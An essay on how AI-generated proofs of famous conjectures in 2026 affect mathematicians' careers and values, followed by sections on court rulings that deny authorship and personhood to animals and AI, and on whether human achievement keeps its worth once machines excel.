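Judging mathematicians by the theorems they proved was sometimes unfair, but it made some sense. Hardly anyone proves a famous conjecture without understanding the subject, so proving a hard theorem was good evidence of understanding, persistence and judgement, none of which a hiring committee can see directly. *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* (Klowden and Tao, 2026) repeats another writer's comparison of credibility to currency, which mathematicians had to earn by proving difficult results before they could spend it on speculation. The effort of proving theorems also kept the literature focused, because people who needed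 two years to prove something usually chose a question that others cared about.

A proof is weaker evidence of a mathematician's ability when an AI can produce one easily. Suppose two people apply for a job, and one spent three years on her theorem while the other got his from an AI in an afternoon. Their papers may look equally good, so the hiring committee can no longer infer much from either paper. Skill at chess likewise lost its value as evidence after Deep Blue.

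Being first to prove a result has also become harder to take seriously. On 23 November Anthropic released a proof of a conjecture by Leslie Valiant, and OpenAI released its own later the same day. Valiant conjectured that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square grid of numbers, grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the grid. Aaronson (2026) writes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that people had regarded the conjecture since the late 1970s as a warm-up for P versus NP, the most famous open problem in computer science. Anthropic proved a stronger bound, but it was first by only a few hours, and it is hard to see why anyone's career should depend on such a margin.

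Priority still seems to matter to mathematicians, however. Within hours of the Riemann announcement, Ravi Vakil (2026), in *Hurried Announcement*, released a draft by Alessandro Masullo that proposes a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis without any use of AI. Brian Conrad had been examining the draft for months, and the plan had been to bring Masullo to Stanford for a year to polish it, but Vakil called the matter urgent. The draft lost most of its value that morning if only priority counts, but it may have become more valuable if mathematicians want a proof they can follow, since the machine's version would run to more than 250,000 pages of ordinary text.

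### New rules for papers and jobs

Theoretical computer scientists, whose field overlaps with mathematics, have been quickest to change their rules. STOC, one of their two leading conferences, adopted experimental rules for 2027 because, its programme committee says, AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each author may therefore submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and named, and each must include a video of an author explaining the work. Authors and reviewers may use AI. The conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions in November, about twice as many as in previous years, so the cap has not reduced the reviewers' workload. The organisers of FOCS, the other leading conference, are surveying researchers about how it should change.

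Hiring may change as well. According to a November post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, a group of faculty has urged hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, plus any earlier ones, and to test how well the candidate understands them. The cut-off makes sense if theorems stopped being good evidence of their authors' ability around that time.

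Both reforms give credit for understanding a result, not just for having it. The video is the weaker test, because an author can read out an explanation that an AI wrote. Answers to live questions are harder to fake. Turing imagined using an oral examination to find out whether a machine understood a sonnet it had written, and committees may now need to test mathematicians' understanding of their own theorems the same way.

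### Lost rank and other losses

On 15 September Aaronson wrote that he expected to prove any future theorem for enjoyment or edification, not "because I'm actually needed to prove it". Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) also quotes him as saying that human mathematicians are "forevermore dethroned" as the planet's main provers of theorems.

Most mathematicians may find it more painful that nobody is waiting for their results than that AI is better at mathematics than they are. Very few were ever the best in the world, and the rest managed to live with that. They were still needed, because there were always more good problems than brilliant people to work on them. AI ends this shortage, since a company can run thousands of copies of its best prover at the same time.

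Mathematicians also care about their rank among colleagues. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked toward proving the Unique Games Conjecture for as long as he had known her. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Aaronson recalls their nine-year-old son taunting her that a robot had solved the problem of her whole career. He writes that it helped that she had always believed the conjecture, even when many colleagues doubted it, and that everyone who cared about solving crisply stated problems was now in the same position. Being in the same position as everyone else would not console someone who minded only about being worse than a machine.

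Some of the grief has little to do with rank. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) recalls knowing of the hypothesis since school as something everyone believed and nobody could prove. He compares its proof to waking up and finding that a mountain outside the bedroom window has vanished. He would have felt the same loss if a human had proved it, but he also fears losing other landmark problems because the machines work so fast.

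Students have more practical worries. Two days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Ken Ono, a mathematician who had left academia for an AI start-up, told about 150 people at Berkeley that they might be graduating into a profession that no longer exists. Quanta Magazine reports that the audience was angry and that he could not get through a slide without more questions. Aaronson admits that he no longer knows what to tell his graduate students about careers. Consoling students about their loss of rank does not address their need for a job, and they might still mourn that loss even with a guaranteed salary.

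The dispute over Navier–Stokes was about authorship and corporate conduct. Buckmaster says that he and Alpöge had made significant progress but had not yet published it. According to Smithsonian Magazine, OpenAI says rumours that two of the Millennium problems had been solved inspired it to work on them. The company began on 1 September and later realised that the rumours were about Alpöge and Buckmaster. OpenAI has denied all the allegations about where its proof came from, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. Aaronson did not try to settle who was right, but wrote that some might call it "unsportsmanlike" for OpenAI to join in with vastly greater resources. He estimated that OpenAI spent at least $15 million on computing. The same complaint would apply to a rich university that did this with human researchers, so it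 isn't an objection to being outperformed by a machine.

After the October release, the Association for Human Mathematics condemned OpenAI. Many people mocked one sentence of its statement, "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson agrees that mathematicians should press AI companies to behave better. But he argues that mathematical problems are there for anyone to solve, that banning AI companies from working on them would protect mathematicians' careers without an argument that it serves the public, and that nobody could enforce such a ban. This is a convincing reply to the demand that companies leave open problems alone, but less so to the narrower complaint that a company that publishes hundreds of barely readable proofs in one day leaves other people to work out what they mean.

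### Three retreats and a Copernican view

Terence Tao, a Fields Medal winner and probably the best-known living mathematician, gave a public lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia on 24 July. He spoke of "a crisis in our mathematical values and practices", as Howlett reports, and told mathematicians to ask why they do mathematics. In his written version, *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), Tao assumes that machines will be able to do research-level work and asks what the goals of research are. This was sensible, since an argument based on AI's limits in July would have been out of date by November.

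In Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026), Tao also said that mathematicians should decide for themselves where to use AI and "not let external actors define" the rules. In an interview quoted in Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence*, he said they would have to organise and "get a little political", and that the field needed an overhaul by the end of the year.

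In March, Tao and Tanya Klowden, who studies art, had already considered what people might say if AI matched experts at everything. They describe three ways of retreating from the question. One is to treat mathematics as just manipulating symbols by exact rules, so it doesn't matter who or what does it. This view is consistent, but it reduces mathematics to what computers do best and gives no guidance on which problems to pursue or how to interest students.

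Another fallback position is that the human mind has an indefinable special quality that no machine can have, however well it performs. Klowden and Tao point out that people also succeed by luck and rote memory, and that we judge machines more harshly for doing the same. They think this position will probably shrink to an ever shorter list of things AI cannot yet do. That prediction is right if the special quality is supposed to show up in performance. If the quality is a soul, an AI's success at proving theorems cannot refute the claim, but then the claim has nothing in particular to do with mathematics.

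The last fallback position is to accept that machines will replace all human thought, and perhaps to welcome the free time. Klowden and Tao warn that people could then lose the ability to monitor or even understand the systems that run their civilisation.

Mathematicians prefer the comparison with chess. No grandmaster has beaten the best engines for decades, yet people still play, study and enjoy the game, and train with the engines. This is good evidence that an activity can survive after machines become better at it than people. It is weaker evidence that mathematics can survive as a profession, because chess players can earn a living from contests between humans that people like to watch, whereas governments and universities have paid mathematicians partly for their theorems.

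Klowden and Tao then propose what they call a Copernican view. People went on caring about the earth just as much after learning from Copernicus that it is one planet among many. Klowden and Tao see human intelligence as one "planet" among others, and think it is pointless to argue about which deserves to be the centre. Freud saw a wound to human self-love, but they draw the more cheerful lesson that people can be attached to something without believing it has a privileged place.

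Unlike the special-status retreat, the Copernican view doesn't depend on human minds being the best. The earth is much smaller than Jupiter, and nobody loves it less for that. But Jupiter doesn't compete with the earth, whereas an AI system can do the work for which a university used to hire a mathematician. The Copernican view therefore addresses wounded pride better than it addresses unemployment.

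### Understanding as the real product

Many mathematicians now say that proving theorems was never the point of mathematics. Bessis takes his motto from the American mathematician Bill Thurston, who held that mathematics produces "clarity and understanding" and that theorems are only a means to it. Thurston had said much the same in a 1994 essay, which Collas (2026) quotes: "What we are producing is human understanding." This view would look like moving the goalposts if it had first appeared in 2026, but Thurston set this standard three decades before machines threatened the old one. Even so, by Bessis's own account, the profession went on giving the best jobs to people who proved the hardest theorems.

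The proofs of 2026 show why the distinction matters. Klowden and Tao had predicted "odorless" proofs, which pass every formal check but lack the signs of insight that experienced readers look for. Moshkovitz's first impressions of the Unique Games proof fit that description. She told Aaronson that it read like the work of someone on psychedelics and was impossible to read without AI help. Pagel expects the Riemann proof to contain new connections between branches of mathematics, but says nobody knows where they are in its 17 million lines. Aaronson thinks mathematicians will be satisfied only when they can explain and reconstruct the ideas for themselves, which he expects to take years.

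If humans fall back on explaining proofs, machines could take over that skill too, and they have already started. Moshkovitz asked OpenAI's Astra model to state one part of the argument clearly, and it did so by combining claims from all over the paper. Rubinstein used three AI systems to write a 265-page guide to the Riemann proof and had a draft out within two days. The guide is far from complete, since it rests on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove, but a shortened version of the proof itself followed on 25 November. Machines could also take over Bessis's own strength, finding the definitions that make a theorem easy. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal at the July congress and now works for Google DeepMind, expects AI to propose conjectures and insightful definitions within a few years.

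A machine can explain a proof to you, but it cannot understand the proof for you, any more than it can get fit for you. A person who finally sees why the primes behave as they do has gained something, however many people or machines saw it earlier. So this part of Thurston's answer, having the understanding, doesn't depend on being best. But if mathematicians rely on it, they may lose some esteem, because people have usually admired the discoverer of an idea more than those who later grasped it.

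Human understanding could also be useful to everyone else. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, argues that society used to need mathematically trained people to build complex systems and now needs them to keep humans in charge of such systems. To do this, people have to understand well enough to notice when something is wrong, but not better than the machine does. They could still fall short if the important arguments become too long for anyone to follow, even with help.

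### Deciding what mathematics is about

Braverman, a computer scientist at Princeton, thinks mathematicians should stop asking what will happen to mathematics and decide what they want to happen. Proving a hard theorem used to settle most questions about what was worth doing. Now that machines can produce proofs in bulk, he says, mathematicians have to judge this openly, and "moving the goalposts" is part of their job, just as appraisers could fairly lower the price of gold if someone found a way to make it cheaply.

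Aaronson, by contrast, scorns people who keep moving the goalposts and deny that AI has achieved anything important, whatever it does. One can agree with both him and Braverman, because Braverman accepts that AI has achieved something important and wants to change what mathematicians reward in each other.

Braverman treats humans as the reference point for mathematical value rather than as competitors an AI could overtake. Some mathematicians have much better taste in problems than others, and an AI might come to have better taste than any of them. It could even predict with perfect accuracy which questions mathematicians will enjoy, just as a good friend may know what you will order in a restaurant. Mathematicians would still have the authority to decide what matters to them, because that authority does not depend on how good they are at deciding.

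Mathematicians can decide what they admire in each other, but not what the public admires or what a government will fund. Braverman's comparison with gold also fits less well than he suggests, because the appraisers in his example have no stake in the price, whereas mathematicians are setting the value of their own work. They are more believable when they lower the value of something they used to be proud of, as Braverman does with raw proofs, than when they say that whatever they still do best was always the important part.

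Braverman separates the complaint that mathematicians waste public money from the complaint that they have lost their prestige. On money, he points out that the whole academic research community in the United States has only about 8,000 members, so supporting it costs society little. But supporting 8,000 people doing something useless would cost just as little, so he still needs his other argument, about keeping humans in charge, to justify paying them.

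The philosopher and mathematician Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2026), in *A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress*, comes to a similar position by asking what progress in mathematics is. On what she calls the *checklist model*, progress means working through a list of major problems that people drew up fairly recently. A machine can finish such a list, and mathematicians would then run out of things to do. On her *generative encounter model*, progress is open-ended, and its direction depends partly on human purposes, desires and experience. Open-endedness alone doesn't reserve a place for humans, because machines could also pose new questions and pursue them without end. Her account keeps a place for people by referring to human purposes, so it relies on the same authority as Braverman's.

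Mathematicians already keep some credit for posing a problem even when a machine solves it. In November an AI proved a conjecture about quantum computing that Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed in 2009. The conjecture still carries both their names, and Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, joked that people should listen to him more since his prediction was right. However, future conjectures may not come from people, and credit for old ones will be little help to a student starting now.

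Others have given up on research as the purpose of the profession. Kasirzadeh cites Logan Graves, who thinks the era of human mathematicians is ending and that they should become something like priests and later monks, keeping up a practice for its own sake. This role is about as safe from machines as any could be, because a machine can't outperform people at being devoted to their own practice. But it is unlikely to satisfy Kirwin Hampshire, a doctoral student whom Kasirzadeh also quotes. In July he described "a profound spiritual crisis" and feared, among other things, that mathematics would survive only as a quaint craft.

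## How courts treat the works and abilities of animals and machines

Claude signed Anthropic's December paper on invariant subspaces, but under US copyright law it cannot be the paper's author. American courts reserve authorship and inventorship for humans, and they have refused to treat elephants as legal persons. The judges in these cases rarely doubted the animal's or machine's abilities, but they thought those abilities had little bearing on the question they had to decide.

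### The monkey selfies

In 2011 the wildlife photographer David Slater left his camera unattended in a reserve on the Indonesian island of Sulawesi, and a crested macaque named Naruto allegedly took several pictures of himself with it. Slater's book of the photographs named him and his company as the copyright owners, but it also described a monkey posing, smiling and pressing the shutter. In 2015 People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA) sued for copyright infringement on Naruto's behalf.

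A federal district court dismissed the claim without a trial, and an appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, upheld the dismissal in *Naruto v. Slater* (2018). The appeal judges never decided whether Naruto had created the photographs in the ordinary sense. They followed an earlier case about whales and navy sonar, which held that animals can sue under a statute only if Congress plainly says so. The Copyright Act does not mention animals, and the judges thought that its wording on inheritance by an author's widow, widower and children implied a human author. PETA objected that the Act does not expressly authorise corporations to sue either. The judges replied that the Supreme Court already treats corporations as persons, and that humans form and own them.

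On this reasoning, a macaque with a better eye than Slater's would have lost too. One of the judges, N. R. Smith, also asked whether animals could carry the duties that come with property, such as paying tax on royalties. The law professor Dorf (2018), in *Specious Speciesism in the Monkey Selfie Case*, calls such reasoning speciesist. He points out that infants have rights without duties, and that a trustee could have spent Naruto's royalties on protecting the macaques' habitat. (Slater did agree, in a settlement with PETA, to give a quarter of his earnings from the book to charities that do this.)

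Dorf suspects that the judges were avoiding an awkward implication: if it is wrong not to pay a monkey for his photographs, it is hard to defend killing pigs for food. He may be right, but the judges also had a more ordinary reason for their ruling, which was the precedent set by the whale case.

Since 2014, the US Copyright Office's manual has listed a photograph taken by a monkey and a mural painted by an elephant among the works the Office will not register. The manual also excludes a song whose applicant names the Holy Spirit as its author. These exclusions evidently don't depend on the creator's ability, because most believers would rank the Holy Spirit well above human songwriters.

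### A picture with no human author

The computer scientist Stephen Thaler built an AI system called the Creativity Machine and applied to register the copyright in one of its pictures, *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, with the machine as author. The US Copyright Office refused, and in March 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington unanimously upheld the refusal. According to IPWatchdog's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Human Authorship Requirement in Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the court read the Copyright Act as making humanity "a necessary condition for authorship".

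The Act does not define "author", so Judge Patricia Millett looked at its other provisions about authors. Copyright usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, passes to heirs, and is transferred by a signed document. A machine has no comparable lifespan, no heirs and no legal capacity to own anything. These provisions are good evidence of what Congress meant, but they do not concern creativity. Millett observed that the android Data in *Star Trek* might be a worse poet than ChatGPT, although his intelligence is comparable to a human's, and she left the question of how to treat such machines to Congress and the Copyright Office. The court took no view on how good the picture was, unlike the readers who rate a story lower when they learn that an AI wrote it.

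When Judge Beryl Howell ruled against Thaler in the lower court in 2023, she reasoned that copyright encourages people to create by promising them exclusive rights, and that a machine needs no such promise. Her reasoning explains why Congress might want to keep the rule, which the law's wording alone does not. But as Thaler argued, the people who build and run the machines do respond to incentives. The appeals court answered that these people can still get copyright in works they make with AI's help.

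On 2 March 2026, the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear Thaler's case (Bomboy, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, 2026). The ruling stands, but the Court has not endorsed it, and the justices could take up human authorship in a later case, according to Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026).

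Thaler might have had a better chance if he had claimed to be the author himself on the grounds that he made the machine. The appeals court held that he had waived this argument, according to Bloomberg Government's *Denial of Copyright to AI 'Author' Affirmed by D.C. Circuit* (2025). The ruling therefore covers only works credited entirely to a machine, and most people who make pictures with AI would name themselves as the author.

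### How much a person has to do

In a January 2025 report on whether AI outputs can have copyright, the Copyright Office concluded that typing prompts into current systems does not make someone an author, because a prompt conveys an idea while the system largely determines how the picture expresses it. Revising the prompt many times does not change this, in the Office's view, because it is like rolling the dice again. People do own what they contribute themselves, such as a drawing that remains visible in the output or the arrangement of AI images in a comic book.

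The Office decides ownership by whether a person controlled what was made. Someone with excellent taste who spends a week writing 600 prompts and keeps the best picture may own nothing, but a person who writes a mediocre story and arranges AI pictures around it owns both the story and the arrangement.

Copyright law in some other countries favors the user more. In Britain, when a computer generates a work without a human author, the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 treats the person who made the arrangements necessary for creating it as the author. The British government asked in a consultation that opened in December 2024 whether to abolish this protection. In China, a man sued a blogger for using, without permission, a picture that the man had made with the image generator Stable Diffusion. The Beijing Internet Court ruled for the man in November 2023, holding that his choice of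 prompts and settings, and his repeated adjustments, made the picture his own intellectual work.

The Chinese court also said that the AI model could not be an author, and the British Act gives the machine no rights. The three countries differ on how much a person must do to own a machine's output, but none lets the machine own it.

### Inventions credited to DABUS

Thaler also applied for patents that named another of his systems, DABUS, as the inventor of a food container and a flashing emergency light. The US Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, ruled against him in 2022 because the Patent Act requires an inventor to be an "individual", which the judges took to mean a human being, as it usually does. The UK Supreme Court reached the same result under the Patents Act 1977 in December 2023, and added that owning DABUS did not entitle Thaler to patents on what it produced.

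The British judges assumed for the sake of argument that DABUS had made the inventions on its own, so its ability was not in dispute. They said they were not deciding whether machine-made inventions should be patentable. South Africa had granted Thaler a patent in 2021, but its patent office checks only whether the forms are filled in properly, so that grant carries little weight.

The rule is easy to evade. The UK Supreme Court suggested that Thaler's case might have gone differently if he had claimed to be the inventor and to have used DABUS as a tool. Owners of inventive machines have a good reason to exaggerate their own part, so a patent register that lists only human inventors is weak evidence that humans do all the inventing.

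### Elephants and the right to liberty

*Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) explains that, under the most widely accepted theory, a legal person is anything that has legal rights or duties. Corporations, ships and towns can all be legal persons, though nobody thinks a ship can suffer. United States law once treated enslaved people as property, even though they plainly could suffer. A being's legal status is therefore a poor guide to its moral status, and a judge who applies the law correctly may still be applying an unjust law.

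The Nonhuman Rights Project, an American campaign group, has tried to free elephants and chimpanzees with *habeas corpus*, a procedure that makes a jailer justify holding someone. Its best-known client was Happy, an Asian elephant who had lived at the Bronx Zoo for 45 years and was the first elephant known to recognise herself in a mirror. The group wanted to move her to a sanctuary and submitted expert statements about elephants' self-awareness, long-term memory, empathy and problem-solving.

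The New York Court of Appeals ruled five to two against Happy, an elephant, in *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Breheny* (2022). The majority called elephants' intelligence essentially undisputed, but held that it did not decide the case, because habeas corpus protects humans "because they are humans". This is an entitlement claim that does not rely on superior skill. The majority also warned that a ruling for Happy would threaten farming, medical research and pet ownership, and said such a change should come from the legislature.

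The Nonhuman Rights Project also lost a Colorado case it brought for five elderly African elephants. In *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Cheyenne Mountain Zoological Society* (2025), the Colorado Supreme Court held that the word "person" in the state's habeas statute does not cover animals, however sophisticated their minds. The general definition the court quoted includes corporations and trusts, so it does not by itself limit the word to humans. The judges also relied on dictionaries and on the principle that legislators would have said so explicitly if they had meant to include elephants.

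Both courts also raised an objection unrelated to species. Habeas corpus normally ends in release, but the Nonhuman Rights Project conceded that it wanted to move the elephants from one kind of captivity to another.

### The New York dissents

Judge Rowan Wilson, dissenting in Happy's case, thought that whether an elephant is a person was the wrong question. Courts had used habeas corpus to free people whom the law treated as property, including James Somerset in England in 1772 and eight enslaved people in New York, whose freedom the state's highest court upheld in 1860. Wilson argued that judges in those cases had asked whether a confinement was unjust, even when existing law allowed it. The majority called the comparison with slavery "odious". Wilson still wrote that humans should have greater rights than elephants, "if only because we make the rules".

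The majority raised a good objection to any test based on intelligence. If an elephant gets a hearing because it is intelligent, a court might deny one to a human who is not, and neither side wanted that. But this shows only that intelligence should not be *necessary* for protection. A court could protect every human and also animals with minds like Happy's. It would then have to decide which animals qualify, and the majority asked about dolphins, dogs, cows and pigs. Wilson was content to let courts decide that case by case.

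The two sides also disagreed about duties. The majority said that legal personhood is often connected with the ability to bear duties, which animals can do "neither individually nor collectively". Wilson answered, much as Dorf had, that young children and profoundly disabled adults have rights without duties. The majority seems to have included "collectively" to cover these people, since other humans can bear duties. Wilson objected that a social contract does not bind people merely because others of their species agreed to it. The majority's argument, like an appeal to the species' chess champion, also needs a reason why one individual should get rights because of what others can do.

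If legal personhood depended on the capacity for duties, some machines might have a stronger claim to it than any elephant. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) describes a proposal by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein to let advanced AI systems own property and make contracts, so that the legal system can hold them accountable. A court could fine such a system or cut off its computing power, and the threat might deter it even if it felt nothing. Happy could not keep a contract, though there is far less doubt about her capacity to suffer than about an AI system's.

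### Laws against AI personhood

Some American legislators have not waited for such a case. In 2022 Idaho barred personhood for AI, animals, "environmental elements" and inanimate objects, but expressly preserved it for corporations. Utah followed in 2024 with Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024), which lists eleven exclusions, including AI, nonhuman animals, land, plants and the weather. Tennessee excluded AI and all machines from its definition of "person" in April 2026. AI Frontiers also counts North Dakota among these states, but Liebman points out that the state's legislators removed the ban before passing their bill and kept only a general definition of "person".

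The earliest of these laws were not mainly about AI. According to Liebman, the sponsor of Idaho's law warned her colleagues about orangutans with rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. Liebman thinks such laws reassert human supremacy while making an exception for business. They do make that exception, but corporations, unlike animals and AI systems, have human owners and managers.

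Several newer bills go further and declare that AI is not conscious. The sponsor of Ohio's bill, Thaddeus Claggett, cited the doctrine that God made humans in his own image, and told reporters that a donkey's ability to speak would not make it human. But whether a machine is conscious is a question of fact that a vote cannot settle. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) criticizes these laws and bills for having neither an expiry date nor a process for reviewing new science. It proposes that bans lapse after ten years unless legislators renew them.

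Supporters of the bans also have practical reasons unrelated to human superiority. A company might blame its software for an accident to avoid paying for the harm. If AI systems could vote, a company could make a million copies of one and win an election. AI Frontiers takes these risks seriously but prefers narrower laws, such as a ban on AI voting. The Nonhuman Rights Project objects that Utah's law stops judges from interpreting the law for themselves. Its court challenge to the law was still pending in June 2026.

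## Whether human achievement keeps its value once machines do better

Courts can reserve the titles of author and inventor for humans, but they cannot make people admire human work. If a machine does something better than any living person, people may wonder whether a human who does it well still deserves esteem, and whether doing it is still worth the effort. The answer depends on why the feat mattered. Some feats matter because they are hard, some because other people need the result, and many for both reasons.

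### What makes a feat an achievement

In *Achievement* (2015), the philosopher Gwen Bradford argues that an achievement consists of a difficult process that competently causes a product. "Competently" means, roughly, that the person succeeds because she understands what she is doing rather than by luck. The product does not have to be useful to anyone.

The philosopher Harvey Lederman (2025) recounts in *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life* that the British mathematician William Shanks calculated π to 707 digits by hand in 1873, but made a mistake at digit 527 that left almost 200 digits wrong. By Bradford's definition, the correct digits are an achievement. The wrong ones are not, because although they took just as much effort, that effort did not cause the product he wanted. A computer can now produce all 707 digits in a fraction of a second, but this changes neither judgment, because the definition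 does not depend on how well anyone else can do the same thing.

Suppose a woman climbs a mountain on foot although a helicopter could land at the top. Her climb is an achievement because it is difficult and she reaches the summit by her own skill. A passenger who arrives by helicopter enjoys the same view but has achieved nothing. Mountaineers evidently agree, since hundreds of people still climb Everest every year even though a French pilot, Didier Delsalle, landed a helicopter on its summit in 2005.

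The helicopter does make a difference if someone needs the climber to arrive. Suppose she is a doctor carrying medicine to a sick man near the summit. Before helicopters existed, her climb would have been difficult and would also have saved his life. If she chose to climb today, she would be making him wait for the sake of her own achievement. The climb would be just as hard, but nobody should admire her for choosing it.

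### Games in a world without work

In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer wants the ball in the hole but agrees not to carry it there, because the game consists of getting it there the hard way. By this definition, walking over a mountain to reach the next valley can become a game once a helicopter is available, because the walker no longer has to climb and chooses to anyway.

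Suits then imagined a utopia in which machines supply everything people want. He argued that people would spend their time playing games, because they would have no necessary work left to do. Those who missed carpentry or science could still build a house by hand or work out an answer that the computers already had.

But Suits did not think everyone would be content. His main character, a grasshopper, has a vision in which people decide that lives spent on games are hardly worth living. They persuade themselves that hand-built houses are better than machine-built ones and that solved scientific problems need solving again, and eventually they ban the computers. So Suits anticipated the suspicion that people praise human work to protect their own importance. He also recognised that a pastime may feel less valuable once people know it is one.

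The philosopher John Danaher is more optimistic. Lederman quotes his view that "Work is bad for most people most of the time", and that we should hasten the day when the economy no longer needs human workers. But Danaher also describes a drawback of automation, which he and Sven Nyholm call the *achievement gap*. When a machine does the hard part of a job, the result may improve while the person contributes less. A doctor who used to work out difficult diagnoses may now only approve the machine's answer. Her patients may do better, but she can take less credit for their recovery. Danaher proposes looking for achievement outside work, including in games.

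Jason Polak, commenting on Lederman's essay, thinks this remedy would suit only a few people. He expects most to find little meaning in life without objectives that go beyond games. Lederman replied that academics are often worse than others at finding value outside their jobs, because they love their jobs. Neither offered evidence. People's current hobbies can't show who is right, since most people who run marathons or play the piano also have work or a family that depends on them.

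### What is lost when nobody needs us

Lederman asks what would be lost if AI went well and met every important need. His first example is discovery. A territory can be discovered only once, so if machines make all the discoveries, nobody can devote their life to making them. This kind of loss is older than AI. When Robert Falcon Scott reached the South Pole in January 1912, he found that Roald Amundsen had arrived a month earlier, and he wrote that he had come "without the reward of priority". Scott's journey was extremely hard and he reached the Pole, so it meets Bradford's definition of achievement, but that was little comfort to him.

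Lederman nevertheless concludes that being first does not matter in itself. Suppose we learned that an alien had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming. We would not think Fleming's life had gone worse, because he still saved the same people. This is a good argument about priority, but the alien kept its discovery to itself, and an AI rival would not. If an AI had given the world penicillin in 1920, Fleming would have lost the chance to save those lives as well as the chance to be first.

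Lederman treats that second loss as real. He thinks that meeting other people's needs makes your own life better, and that a world without necessary work would lack something valuable. But he denies that such a world would be worse on balance, because much work is miserable, and love, friendship, art and freely chosen projects could more than make up for what disappears. He also thinks it would be narcissistic to regret the end of disease because you lose the chance to be a hero.

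He compares the loss to the dying dialects of Val Camonica, an Italian valley where his wife's family lives. The dialects have different words for boiled and dried chestnuts, and for each short stretch of the path to the summer pastures. Young people no longer speak them, and many leave for better lives. People grieve for the old ways without wanting to return to a time when they weren't sure of a meal.

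The comparison shows that someone can reasonably grieve for a thing and still be glad overall that it is gone, but not that displaced workers will be better off. Lederman told another reader that he was deliberately considering the best case, and that how society shares the gains from AI is a more important practical question. He also admits that his argument does little to ease his own grief. His training taught him to produce knowledge, not just acquire it, and he doubts he would know how to be proud of a life spent on friends, art and games.

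### The argument from scarcity

Scott Aaronson, on whose blog Lederman's essay appeared, had already looked for a value in human work that does not depend on its quality. In his 2024 talk on human specialness, Aaronson says he had never wanted to frame any of the poems or pictures he made with AI, however good they were, because he could refresh the page and get a thousand others about as good. An AI can always produce something else, so it is never committed to any one work. A person has time to make only a few things, so choosing to make one of them means something. He suggests that human frailty and mortality will remain the main source of our specialness after the other sources have gone.

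Aaronson concedes that this is unfair to the machine, which might seem like a genius if people agreed to ignore its other outputs. This points to a weakness in the argument. A programmer could let an AI paint one picture and then destroy every copy of the AI. The picture would be as unrepeatable as any human painting, but some people who dislike AI art would probably still not want it, since the AI label lowered the price of even one-off canvases in the experiment by Horton and colleagues.

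Scarcity is also not enough to make something good. A dull poem that a man writes on his only free evening is as unrepeatable as a masterpiece. The argument works better as an account of why choices matter. Readers may care that a novelist gave six years of her life to one story because she could not have those years again. That is a reason to value her commitment, whether or not the story is better than an AI's. But this holds only while people have limited time, and Aaronson himself asks whether technology might one day let people live forever or copy themselves.

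### Chess and Go after the machines won

The mathematicians who take heart from the survival of chess can point to its many players. The website Chess.com opened in 2007, ten years after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, and announced its 100 millionth member in December 2022. That total includes many inactive accounts, and the pandemic and a popular television drama about chess brought in many newcomers. No comparable count exists for 1997, when most people played at home or in clubs. The membership figure is enough to rule out the fear that nobody would bother to play, but it doesn't show that Deep Blue helped chess.

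Machines now play chess better than people, but few people prefer to watch them. Ashe Vazquez Nunez, writing on the forum LessWrong, says that no more than a few hundred people at a time follow the yearly computer championship, while human chess has flourished online, and attributes this to human drama. Polak complains, however, that the human world championship has become less interesting because players now prepare so much with computers, and says this is why some are taking up a variant that shuffles the starting position.

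Professional Go players made significantly better decisions after programs overtook them. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) found this by using a superhuman program to assess more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. Players also made novel moves more often, and those moves tended to be better than earlier novel moves. This is evidence that professionals, at least, don't stop trying once they can't be the best. It is weaker evidence of human creativity, because a program assessed the moves, and a move that someone learns from a program can count as new the first time a human plays it.

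Reports from 2026 suggest that players do a lot of such learning. According to Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think*, professionals train every day with programs such as KataGo and copy their moves instead of developing their own style. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, chooses the same move as AI more than 37 per cent of the time. According to Jang's Korean article *AI's Advance Since AlphaGo* (2026), Lee Sedol, who lost to AlphaGo in 2016, says the difference in skill between himself and Shin is like the difference between heaven and earth.

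In July 2026 Shin played three games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap, placing two stones on the board before KataGo's first move. The game designer Frank Lantz discussed the match with Nate Morse, an American Go teacher, in *go lives*. Morse values the handicap at about 18 points and says that another strong program, FineArt, wins about 90 per cent of its games against professionals given the same handicap. Shin lost the first game and won the other two, the last by 11.5 points. In one of the wins he played a long, complicated opening sequence he had memorised with KataGo's help.

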